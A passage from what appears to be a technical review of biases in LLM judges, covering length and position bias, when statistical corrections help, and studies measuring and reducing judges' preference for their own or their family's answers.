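To demonstrate the result on real verdicts, Xu and colleagues used 48 pools of answers, with three random draws for each combination of four open-weight judges and four pool sizes. For each value of c they tried, they refitted all the other parameters and recorded how well the model fit the verdicts. They measured differences in fit in nats, the units of natural logarithms. A difference of 3 nats means one fit makes the data about 20 times as probable as the other.

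Moving c by up to 1 in either direction changed the best fit by 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools, which ranged from 240 to 6,320 comparisons. The algebra guarantees this result, so the test illustrates the theorem rather than adding evidence for it. An analyst can go wrong by moving c without refitting the qualities. The researchers did this in an earlier version of the test, and the fit fell sharply, which made the data look informative when they were not.

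Katoch and colleagues make a related argument about leaderboards, whose operators often respond to unstable rankings by collecting more comparisons. They ranked the MT-Bench models from the same verdicts with and without terms for the judge's biases. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, which means they ordered one pair of models in ten differently. In simulations with 30 models and an unbalanced schedule of comparisons, the accuracy of the uncorrected rankings levelled off below that of the corrected ones, even at the largest sample sizes. The corrected model contains the right bias terms in these simulations, so they show what a leaderboard loses by omitting the terms but not whether the terms can be estimated from real verdicts.

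Adding judges doesn't solve the problem either. If judge j has bias c_j, an analyst can add δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from every judge's bias, again without changing any prediction. The δ cancels when we subtract one judge's bias from another's, so a panel can show that one judge favors elaboration more than another, but not how biased either of them is. Han and Kim found that judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

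### Why position bias escapes

The same answer can come first in one comparison and second in another. Judging a pair in both orders therefore separates κ from quality, as it did for the news summaries, and also from elaboration. Changing the qualities cannot reproduce the effect of κ, because raising the quality of answer a helps it in both orders.

Whether quality and bias can be told apart depends on how often each model appeared in each position. If one model always came first, its quality could not be separated from the advantage of its position. The MT-Bench data have a milder form of this problem. Katoch and colleagues report that Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while Llama 13B appeared first far more often than second. They estimated a position effect of −0.165, which favours the second answer and would therefore have helped Claude. Their printed interval runs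 from −0.253 to +0.076, but the plus sign may be a misprint, because an upper end of −0.076 would make the interval almost exactly symmetric around the estimate. In that case the interval would exclude zero, and the effect would be better established than it looks.

Whether an analyst can recover ties also depends on what the protocol records. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a judge or a human rater must always choose a winner, the choices can't show how often the right verdict was a tie. A 60–40 split in favour of A could arise if there were no true ties, or if half the verdicts were really ties and the rest favoured A by 30 to 20. An analyst can distinguish these cases if the rater is allowed to declare a tie, but not by collecting more forced choices.

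### One quality score per model

The theorem also doesn't cover length-controlled AlpacaEval, whose regression gives each model one quality score, whereas Xu and colleagues give one to each answer. A model writes 805 answers, and their lengths differ from the baseline's by varying amounts. The model's quality score could account for the length effect only if it changed from one instruction to the next, but the regression keeps it fixed. The verdicts therefore determine the length coefficient.

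The verdicts determine the effect of length only under another assumption. Apart from the term for the instruction's difficulty, the regression treats all of a model's answers as equally good, so if the longer ones win more often, the regression attributes the difference to length. But a model may write longer and better answers when it knows more about the subject. The regression then removes part of the benefit of knowledge along with the effect of length. The estimate is again the bias plus the relation between quality and length, this time among the answers of one model.

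Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict through length when it shouldn't. Regression can isolate this effect only if nothing else influences both the length and the verdict. The truncation trick in the previous section deliberately breaks this condition, because the developer shortens exactly the answers that were going to lose. The penalty that Dubois and colleagues added to limit the trick is a prior, and it changes which term the regression attributes the verdicts to. If they had given every answer its own quality score, the theorem would apply and the length coefficient would depend entirely on such a prior.

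The length coefficient that Katoch and colleagues report for MT-Bench depends on the same assumption, since they too fit one ability per model. Their estimate of GPT-4's preference for its own family is less reliable, because every answer an OpenAI model writes comes from that family, so the model's fitted ability can absorb the whole effect. With GPT-4 as the judge, raising the ability of every OpenAI model by 0.4 and lowering the family preference by 0.4 leaves every pairwise prediction the same. Katoch and colleagues also fit GPT-4's pointwise scores, but these can separate ability from family preference only if we assume that the scores are free of the same preference. The estimate of +0.411 may therefore reflect the penalty in the fitting procedure more than the verdicts. They also report that the correction raised provider-affiliated models the most, although removing a judge's favouritism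 should lower the models it favours.

### When the correction helps and when it harms

A correction can be right, by luck or good judgement, even if the verdicts alone can't identify it. If the scores are left uncorrected, each elaborate answer has an error of c, the bias, relative to the plain answers. Correcting them removes the bias but also the real difference in quality between elaborate and plain answers, so the error becomes roughly the size of that difference. As a rough rule, correcting helps if the bias is larger than the real difference and harms if it is smaller.

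LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human labels, includes groups in which the worse answer was designed to look attractive. In one of these groups, Neighbor, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini preferred it in 40%. Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that combined the judge's verdict with the differences in length and formatting. Agreement with the human labels rose from 58% to 86% on Neighbor and from 63% to 80% on another adversarial group. Agreement fell from 94% to 93% on the ordinary pairs, where the judge chose the longer answer about as often as people did.

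These gains don't contradict the theorem, because the regression learned from the human labels. They are also less impressive than they look, because the corrected judge does no better than always picking the shorter answer. If the longer answer is better in 13% of the Neighbor pairs, that rule would be right about 87% of the time.

On SummEval's news summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores. Correcting for length there without human labels lowered recall, the share of the truly best items that a ranking puts at the top, from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. Recall also fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers to each prompt. But Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which also favors detailed answers, so the drop there may only mean that the corrected judge no longer had the same preference as GPT-4.

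To find where the correction starts to do harm, Xu and colleagues simulated judges and varied the correlation between quality and the feature. The benefit fell steadily as the correlation rose, and it turned into harm at 0.22 for a weak bias (c = 0.5) and at 0.60 for a strong one (c = 3), as the rough rule would suggest. Harm also began at a lower correlation in small pools, at 0.22 with 15 answers and 0.52 with 60. The strength of the priors hardly mattered. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these figures as a threshold, and an analyst without trusted labels wouldn't know the correlation anyway.

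### Fifteen judges on a test with known quality

To compare judges, Xu and colleagues built answers whose quality they knew. Each answer was an overview of the Moon made of six statements drawn from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half the answers also had an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after each statement. The researchers kept this elaboration almost uncorrelated with quality, so the correction's assumption nearly held. Each pool had 30 answers, five of them entirely correct, and recall is the share of those five that ended up in the top five. Random guessing would score 0.17.

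| Judge | Pools | Elaboration ĉ | First position κ̂ | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | +1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
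| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | +1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
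| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The first five judges gain 0.20 to 0.32 from the correction. With no position effect, Llama would choose the more elaborate of two equally good answers about 86% of the time. The more capable judges gain nothing, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly prefers brevity, gets worse. The correction generally hurts judges that don't need it. It lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79 for a simulated judge with no bias.

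Most of the frontier judges have only one to three pools, so their perfect scores are weak evidence. The lowest p-value that Xu and colleagues' exact test can return is 0.25 with three pools and 0.063 with five. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen, with ten pools each, are statistically significant on their own. The average gain of 0.24 across the first five judges is also significant, but those judges have the clearest bias, so we can infer little from it about judges in general.

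The test was also too easy for the best judges. Seven of the fifteen found all five correct answers without help, so no correction could have improved their results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the correlation of −0.84 they report between a judge's uncorrected recall and its gain. A judge with perfect recall can still be biased. The position estimates, which don't depend on the prior in the way the elaboration estimates do, imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 favour the first of two equal answers by odds of about four to one. Their recall stayed at 1.00 because every pair appeared in both orders and the false statements were easy to spot. Haiku shows almost no position bias here, although it nearly always chose the second of two news summaries in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

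Separate tests using pairs of answers with equal content show what the elaboration term measures. GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate answer and always chose the version with Markdown formatting, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler. Norman and colleagues measured a length bias of only 0.010 for the same model using ordinary MT-Bench answers. Both findings can be true because a preference for longer answers can go undetected in ordinary answers if the longer ones are slightly worse.

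The benefit does not depend on the complex statistical model either. Using an ordinary fit to subtract the part of each answer's score associated with length gave the five biased judges the same average recall of 0.85. Judging both orders and taking the majority left their average recall at 0.61, where it started, because this method addresses position bias but not elaboration bias.

### Using trusted labels to decide

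One way to test the assumption is with a few anchor labels, which are trusted verdicts on pairs from the same pool. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one does. This checks whether the correction is an improvement, but it doesn't measure the bias.

The rule is conservative. In 6,000 trials with ten anchors, it never turned the correction on where length reflected real quality. These trials reuse 60 pools, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6% of pools. But where the correction would have helped, the rule turned it on in only 34% of cases with ten anchors and 59% with 40. Average recall with 40 anchors was 0.76, compared with 0.61 for no correction and 0.85 for always correcting.

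Xu and colleagues suggest that the anchors could come from people or from a stronger judge. A stronger judge is cheaper than people, but if it shares the weaker judge's bias toward elaborate answers, its labels will make that bias look like an accurate judgment of quality. Anchors from GPT-4 would probably have had this effect on Nectar.

### The same content at two lengths

An analyst who controls the answers can make the bias identifiable by showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. The two versions share one quality score, which cancels when the judge compares them:

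$$\log \frac{P(\text{elaborate wins})}{P(\text{plain wins})} = c,$$

plus or minus κ, depending on the order. In the earlier example, suppose we write an elaborate version of answer A. If the bias is 0.8, the new version beats the old one 69% of the time. If there is no bias, it wins 50% of the time. The rows of the table no longer make the same predictions.

Xu and colleagues analysed the verdicts from their 48 pools twice, once with a separate quality score for each version of a text and once with the same score for both versions. The table shows how much the fit changed, in nats, when they moved c by up to 1 from its estimate.

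| Texts in the pool, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quality scores | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Shared quality scores | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

Even the smallest figure, 10.8 nats, means that the best value of c makes the verdicts about 50,000 times as probable as the worst value in the range. More data now improve the estimate, as they ordinarily do. A strong prior on quality still pulls the estimate of c towards zero, but with a weak one the estimate is within about 0.09 of the value the data alone would give.

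The verdicts are the same in both rows of the table. All the extra information comes from the assumption that the two versions are equally good, which the verdicts can't test. If elaboration really improves a text by d, the log-odds in the formula become c + d. Raising d and lowering c by the same amount leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the verdicts still can't separate quality from bias, though the problem is smaller than before. How well the method works depends on how well the rewriting keeps the two versions equal in quality.

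### Does a rewrite change only the length?

Small edits can change an answer's style while leaving its quality nearly the same. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers, or to trim them slightly. For example, "The answer is (B)" might become "the most appropriate answer in this case would be (B)". Computer science graduate students then compared 250 rewritten answers with the originals on a five-point scale, where 3 means equally good. The average was 3.01 for factual consistency, 2.96 for completeness and 2.94 for overall quality. The students rated the rewritten answer worse overall in 6.3% of individual ratings. A formal test showed that the averages were within 0.30 of 3.

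Equality on average is enough to estimate an average bias, even if some pairs are unequal. But a margin of 0.30 points is wide compared with the effects being measured. The lengthened answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, while the shortened ones lowered it by 0.60. The rewrites were also slight, so the result doesn't extend to answers that double in length. The claim that nothing else changed is much harder to support for Soumik's expansions, which are about 2.8 times the original length.

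Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. In *RATE*, a study of reward models, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change only whether a film review began with a vowel, but it also corrected spelling mistakes. In one example, the original review was full of typos and received a reward of −7.6, while the rewritten one received −5.6. A researcher who compared the two would wrongly attribute the original's lower reward to its opening vowel instead of its typos.

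Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the review twice. GPT-4o first removes the opening vowel and then puts one back, and they compare the two rewritten versions, ignoring the original. Both versions have clean spelling and score −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. When Reber and colleagues put typos into more of the words in the reviews that began with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. They then applied the method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers gives. They suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models comes from how researchers measured it.

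The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. Correcting typos satisfies the first assumption, since GPT-4o does it in both directions. Changes of length may not satisfy it, because a model tends to add an example or an explanation when it lengthens an answer and to drop something when it shortens one. These changes don't cancel, and some of them alter the quality of the answer. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so somebody still has to read the pairs and decide whether they differ only in the intended way.

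## Can self-preference be removed?

Researchers can't change who wrote an answer without changing the text, so to measure self-preference they have to estimate how an unbiased judge would have evaluated it. They disagree about how to do this.

*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) tested four language models as judges of word definitions, some taken from five English dictionaries and the rest written by the same four models. Across 8,000 blind pairs, it reports raw self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points when a model judged its own output. Some of this preference could be deserved, if one model writes the clearest definitions. But the four judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.357), so a quality difference they could all see is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

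### Biased or right?

One solution is to subtract the verdict of a more neutral judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, introduced the DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of unrelated models gives them. If δ is how much better the judge's answer really is and b is its bias towards itself, then

$$\text{DBG} = \operatorname{mean}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

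The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. Subtracting the panel's win rate from the judge's can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B's answers had a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B when Qwen was the judge, and 50.0% when Llama was. This gap suggests self-preference, but the win rate was 54.5% when the panel judged, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers.

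A high DBG score can come from incompetence as well as bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge that picks at random chooses its own answers 50% of the time. If those answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points, even though it has no preference for itself. The same bias also adds less to the score when one model is much better than the other. A bias of b = 1 raises a win rate of 50% to 73%, but a win rate of 95% only to 98%.

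*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a panel to sort individual verdicts. A judge's vote for its own answer is *legitimate self-preference* if the panel agrees and *illegitimate self-preference* if the panel prefers the other answer. If the judge and panel both choose the other answer, the verdict counts as unbiased agreement. These categories are useful for testing a remedy, which should change only the illegitimate votes. But an illegitimate vote may be an ordinary mistake that the judge would have made no matter who wrote the answer.

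Most of the same team later added a control for this. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for it, then replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again:

$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's inferior answer}).$$

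On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time. It voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often (Δ = −4.7 points), so the 32.9% rate is not evidence of self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the control. That average understates the bias of some judges, because cases with a negative Δ count as reductions of more than 100% and offset cases where much of the bias remains. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, and 23.3 points of this remained after the control, though on only 58 questions. Δ was significantly above zero in about half of the experiments. Large models were more likely than small ones to keep some self-preference, the opposite of what the DBG scores suggested.

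### Equal answers and outside judges

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid human labels and panel verdicts by comparing only answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders, and its bias was

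$$\beta = P(\text{its own answer wins in both orders}) - P(\text{a designated outside answer wins in both orders}).$$

Each score is the rate at which a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus a baseline rate from pairs written by two other models, with one answer designated in advance. Scores ranged from +0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

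Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove the judge's general taste in style, though they say it does. The baseline includes every pair of other models' answers twice, counting wins for a different answer each time. If the judge picks the same answer when the order changes, that pair adds exactly one win across the two counts. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its tastes. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them will score above this baseline, even if it likes them just as much in other models' answers.

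The answers may not be equally good either. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, twice the largest gap at which two answers counted as equal. Experts also grouped 1,000 answers by quality, a set that deliberately included close cases, and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

The newest study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), compares how different judges rank the same answer. Eight current models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The measure of bias is the average rank an answer received from the other seven judges minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it. The table's two rank columns are calculated from the study's win rates and average ranks, and the last column is the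 study's own estimate, adjusted for the order of the answers.

| Judge | Rank of its answers by the other seven | Rank by itself | Self-preference, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
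| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate at 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could hardly have gained more than one place. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

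This comparison controls for the quality of the answer, because every judge ranks the same text, but it doesn't control for taste. A model that favors caution will write cautious answers and rank them highly. The outside judges also widen the gap, because each moves its own answer up its list and pushes the others down. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher than the others did.

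### Recognition and familiarity

The right remedy depends on why judges favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, and proposed that recognition partly causes the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, similarly found a correlation of 0.63 between claiming an answer and preferring it, among cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. But a model asked which of two answers it wrote may name the one it agrees with, which would produce the same correlation.

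Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries with their control, and the effect reversed. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. This removes much of the original evidence that recognition leads to favouritism, though it doesn't rule out recognition in other models.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested another cause in 2024, which is that judges favour text that is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which describes how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens,

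$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big),$$

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens the model considered probable. Ansari and colleagues report that in this work, judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. If familiarity is the cause, a judge would also favour a person or a rival model that happened to write the same way, and making it worse at recognising itself would not help.

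Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference when the answers contained no writing by the models. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. They then scored all 300 selections without being told which model had made them. The models had recognisable tastes, since a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average preference for a judge's own selections was only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. This estimate excludes two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores, and including them raises it to 0.18 points.

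Chae and colleagues take the result as evidence against familiarity, but it is weak evidence. Every model chose from the same sentences and the judges read them in shuffled order, so the perplexity of a selection may have depended little on which model chose it. Judges also varied around the average. When the analysis let the preference differ by judge, its standard deviation across judges was 0.4 to 0.6 points, so some judges probably favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

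### The identity a judge is given

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was its own or that it came from another language model. Half of these labels were false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with attributing it to another model, and the selection's true source made no significant difference. The effect was smaller for full-length research proposals (0.20 points on a ten-point scale), where judges rated proposals labelled as their own as more novel but less feasible.

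Telling a model that it is a different model can also change which one it favours. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names next to each. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, 94.3% of its choices favoured GPT over Gemini. When it was told that it was Gemini, only 0.2% did. When it was not told its identity, 52.7% did. The models even favoured Kingo, a fictional model, when told that they were Kingo.

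Lehr and colleagues tested whether models' ratings favour options linked to their own identity, though not how models judge their own answers. GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT and criticised Gemini at 5.17 out of 7, and one with the opposite views at 4.98. When it was assigned Gemini's identity, it rated the first candidate at 5.05 and the second at 5.12. Across all such tests, the models' ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. Instructing the models to be neutral and unbiased lowered this only to 64.9%.

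This cause is the easiest to remove, but removing it helps least because most judges already work without labels. Ansari and colleagues found strong self-preference with the names hidden, and showing the names reduced it by 0.09 places. Labels had a different effect in the story experiment, where they directly identified the judge's own selections. Model names do this only if the judge can identify its own name, and some models can't. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both replied that they were Claude 2.0.

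Hiding authorship should matter more when a model reviews and revises its own draft, because the conversation shows that the model wrote it. Putting the draft into a new conversation without saying where it came from would remove that information, but the draft would still be in the model's own style.

### Shared training and model families

A judge may also favour models trained on data that it or a closely related model produced. This bias is called *preference leakage*. Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one, and the new model picks up some of the older one's traits. Preference leakage could therefore bias a comparison even when the judge wrote neither answer.

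Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same dataset reduced self-preference in both. This fits the idea that judges respond to shared habits, since a judge has less reason to prefer either of two models that write alike. But this isn't a practical remedy, because a judge's developer can't retrain every model the judge will assess. The judge may also still favour both models over a third with different training.

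Family resemblance seems to matter almost as much as authorship. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They say that this can't separate a preference for the family from a preference for the judge's own answer, because the average includes both. But their two averages are enough for a rough separation. Let s be how many places a model raises its own answer compared with judges from other families, and t how many places its sibling raises it. Then

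$$\frac{s + t}{2} = 1.27, \qquad s - \frac{t}{7} = 1.22.$$

The second equation describes the original measure, in which the sibling is one of the seven other judges. The solution is s ≈ 1.39 and t ≈ 1.16. A sibling's favouritism is therefore more than 80% as strong as the author's own, so replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge of Sol's answers would probably remove little of the favouritism.

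Not every model family strongly favors itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on HealthBench, a medical benchmark where the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points, but the Llama family showed no strong preference for itself. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. However, detailed criteria don't generally remove self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked only for an overall ranking, self-preference hardly changed (1.26 places).

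### Disguising the author

If judges favour their own style, changing the style should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested this on QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Five models each chose an option and explained why, then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. When the researchers replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge became less likely to recognise the answer as its own, and less likely to vote for it when the answer was wrong.

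Replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference, apparently without making the answers worse. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human raters found the original and altered versions equally good in a check of 500 examples. Rewriting programs in a different style, while making sure they still passed the same tests, also reduced self-preference.

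Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. They suggest that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer whose conclusion matched its own. For example, a judge that had picked option B when answering the question would still favor option B when judging. The paraphrasing may also have weakened the rival's explanation, since a model may not restate an argument well when it has reached a different conclusion.

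One experiment compared the effects of style and belief by attaching the judge's reasoning to the rival's correct option and the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong one. The three larger models became more likely to choose the correct option when the reasoning for it was their own. Style could therefore sometimes outweigh the judge's original belief.

Having a third model rewrite both answers worked better. When Chen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to put both into the same "attractive" style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Part of the improvement may come from the answers becoming more similar in quality, which lowers the DBG score of a judge that is guessing.

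Mahbub and Feng argue that self-preference cannot be completely eliminated, because that would require the judge's decisions to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. Their argument is convincing for a judge that has only its own knowledge. But a judge that also receives the correct answer, or the result of running a program, has a reason to reject its own answer.

Whether acting on a belief counts as self-preference is also debatable. A judge that wrongly thinks option B is right will vote for B whoever wrote it, which is a mistake about the question rather than favouritism. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the QuALITY test with their control, the apparent bias disappeared for two of three models and fell from 35.3 to 6.5 points for the third, Llama 4 Scout. They also tried a stricter control across their experiments, using only rival answers that made the same mistake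 as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise, so shared beliefs probably don't explain all the remaining bias.

### Steering the judge

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to change the judge instead of the answers. They used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it runs. The simpler of their two methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages the activations h from unbiased verdicts and subtracts the average from biased ones:

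$$v = \operatorname{mean}\big(h_{\text{unbiased}}\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(h_{\text{biased}}\big).$$

Adding v should then push the judge towards unbiased verdicts. The other method uses optimization to find a vector that makes the desired verdict more probable and the biased one less probable. Both methods were tested on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own summaries of news articles with those of GPT-3.5. For comparison, the judge was also trained with DPO on examples of all three kinds of verdict.

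The table shows how many votes each method changed. The last column shows the overall effect, assuming the judge cast 100 votes of each kind, so that 200 of the 300 were correct before any intervention.

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself changed | Deserved votes for itself changed | Correct votes for the rival changed | Correct votes out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 184 |
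| CAA, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 187 |
| Optimized vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% | 62 |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 200 |
| DPO training | 49% | 11% | 8% | 230 |

In the headline result, the CAA vectors corrected 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for itself, but they also reversed nearly all the deserved ones. They mostly made the judge vote for its rival, which is a different bias. If deserved and undeserved votes were equally common, none of the four vectors would make the judge more accurate. DPO would, because it corrected only half of the undeserved votes but spoiled few of the others. The real mix of votes could change these totals, but a method that reverses 93% of deserved votes would improve accuracy only if the judge's votes for itself were usually wrong.

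Adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt changed none of the undeserved votes. The study also reports that the reminder changed every deserved vote, which is so implausible that the figure may be the share of deserved votes that stayed the same.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the model's activations, so that no single vector can isolate it. A simpler possibility is that a judge that votes for its own inferior summary has mistaken it for the better one. Nothing inside the model would then distinguish an undeserved vote from a deserved one, and only making the judge better at assessing quality would help.

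### Changing the question or the judge

Yang and colleagues asked the judge to choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, and took the majority verdict, instead of asking which answer was better overall. The idea is that a familiar style might sway an overall impression but has less influence on a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate. Across four judges, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at identifying clearly better answers. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been below 20%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

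Excluding a model's votes on its own answers is more reliable. This removes direct self-preference entirely, because no judge votes on a comparison that includes its own answer. It can change the ranking even with a large panel. When all eight of Ansari and colleagues' judges voted, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, with an average rank of 4.30 against 4.39. Without the models' votes on their own answers, Sonnet ranks ahead, with an average of 4.47 against 4.67.

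A model should be excluded from judging outputs from its whole family, since judges favor models in the same family almost as much as themselves. With four families, any comparison between two of them leaves two others to judge it. But different judges then decide different comparisons, so their other biases no longer affect every system equally. Exclusion also requires knowing which models are related, and developers often don't disclose which models wrote their training data.

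### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, kept the biased judges and tried to correct their ratings without human labels. They started with Elo ratings, in which a model's rating R changes after each comparison according to

$$R \leftarrow R + K\,(r - \hat p).$$

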